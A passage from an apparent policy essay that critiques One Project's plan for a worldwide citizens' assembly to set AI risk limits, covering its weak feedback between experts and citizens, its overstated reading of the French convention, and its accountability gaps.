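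| Must the US and China take part? | No, but limits would achieve little without them | Not at first; each waits for the other | China need not |

One Project's plan is closest to the simple division of labour and has the same weakness. The assemblies would decide the goals and the technical body would work out how to achieve them, but the plan does not describe how the experts would return to the citizens with new questions. In the invented example, the technical body would have to choose by itself between the middle and highest estimates, and so decide how much risk the public would bear.

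The plan also relies too much on the French case, because One Project wrongly describes the convention's recommendations as binding. No government has yet agreed to be bound by a worldwide citizens' assembly. Governments would have to give an assembly that power by treaty, so even this plan would begin with ordinary negotiations between states.

Accountability would be even harder to achieve, because voters can remove a government that accepted too much risk but not the members of an assembly that has ended. One Project could reduce this problem by letting states override a red line if they published their reasons and voted on them openly, making its plan similar to the rule in Ostbelgien.
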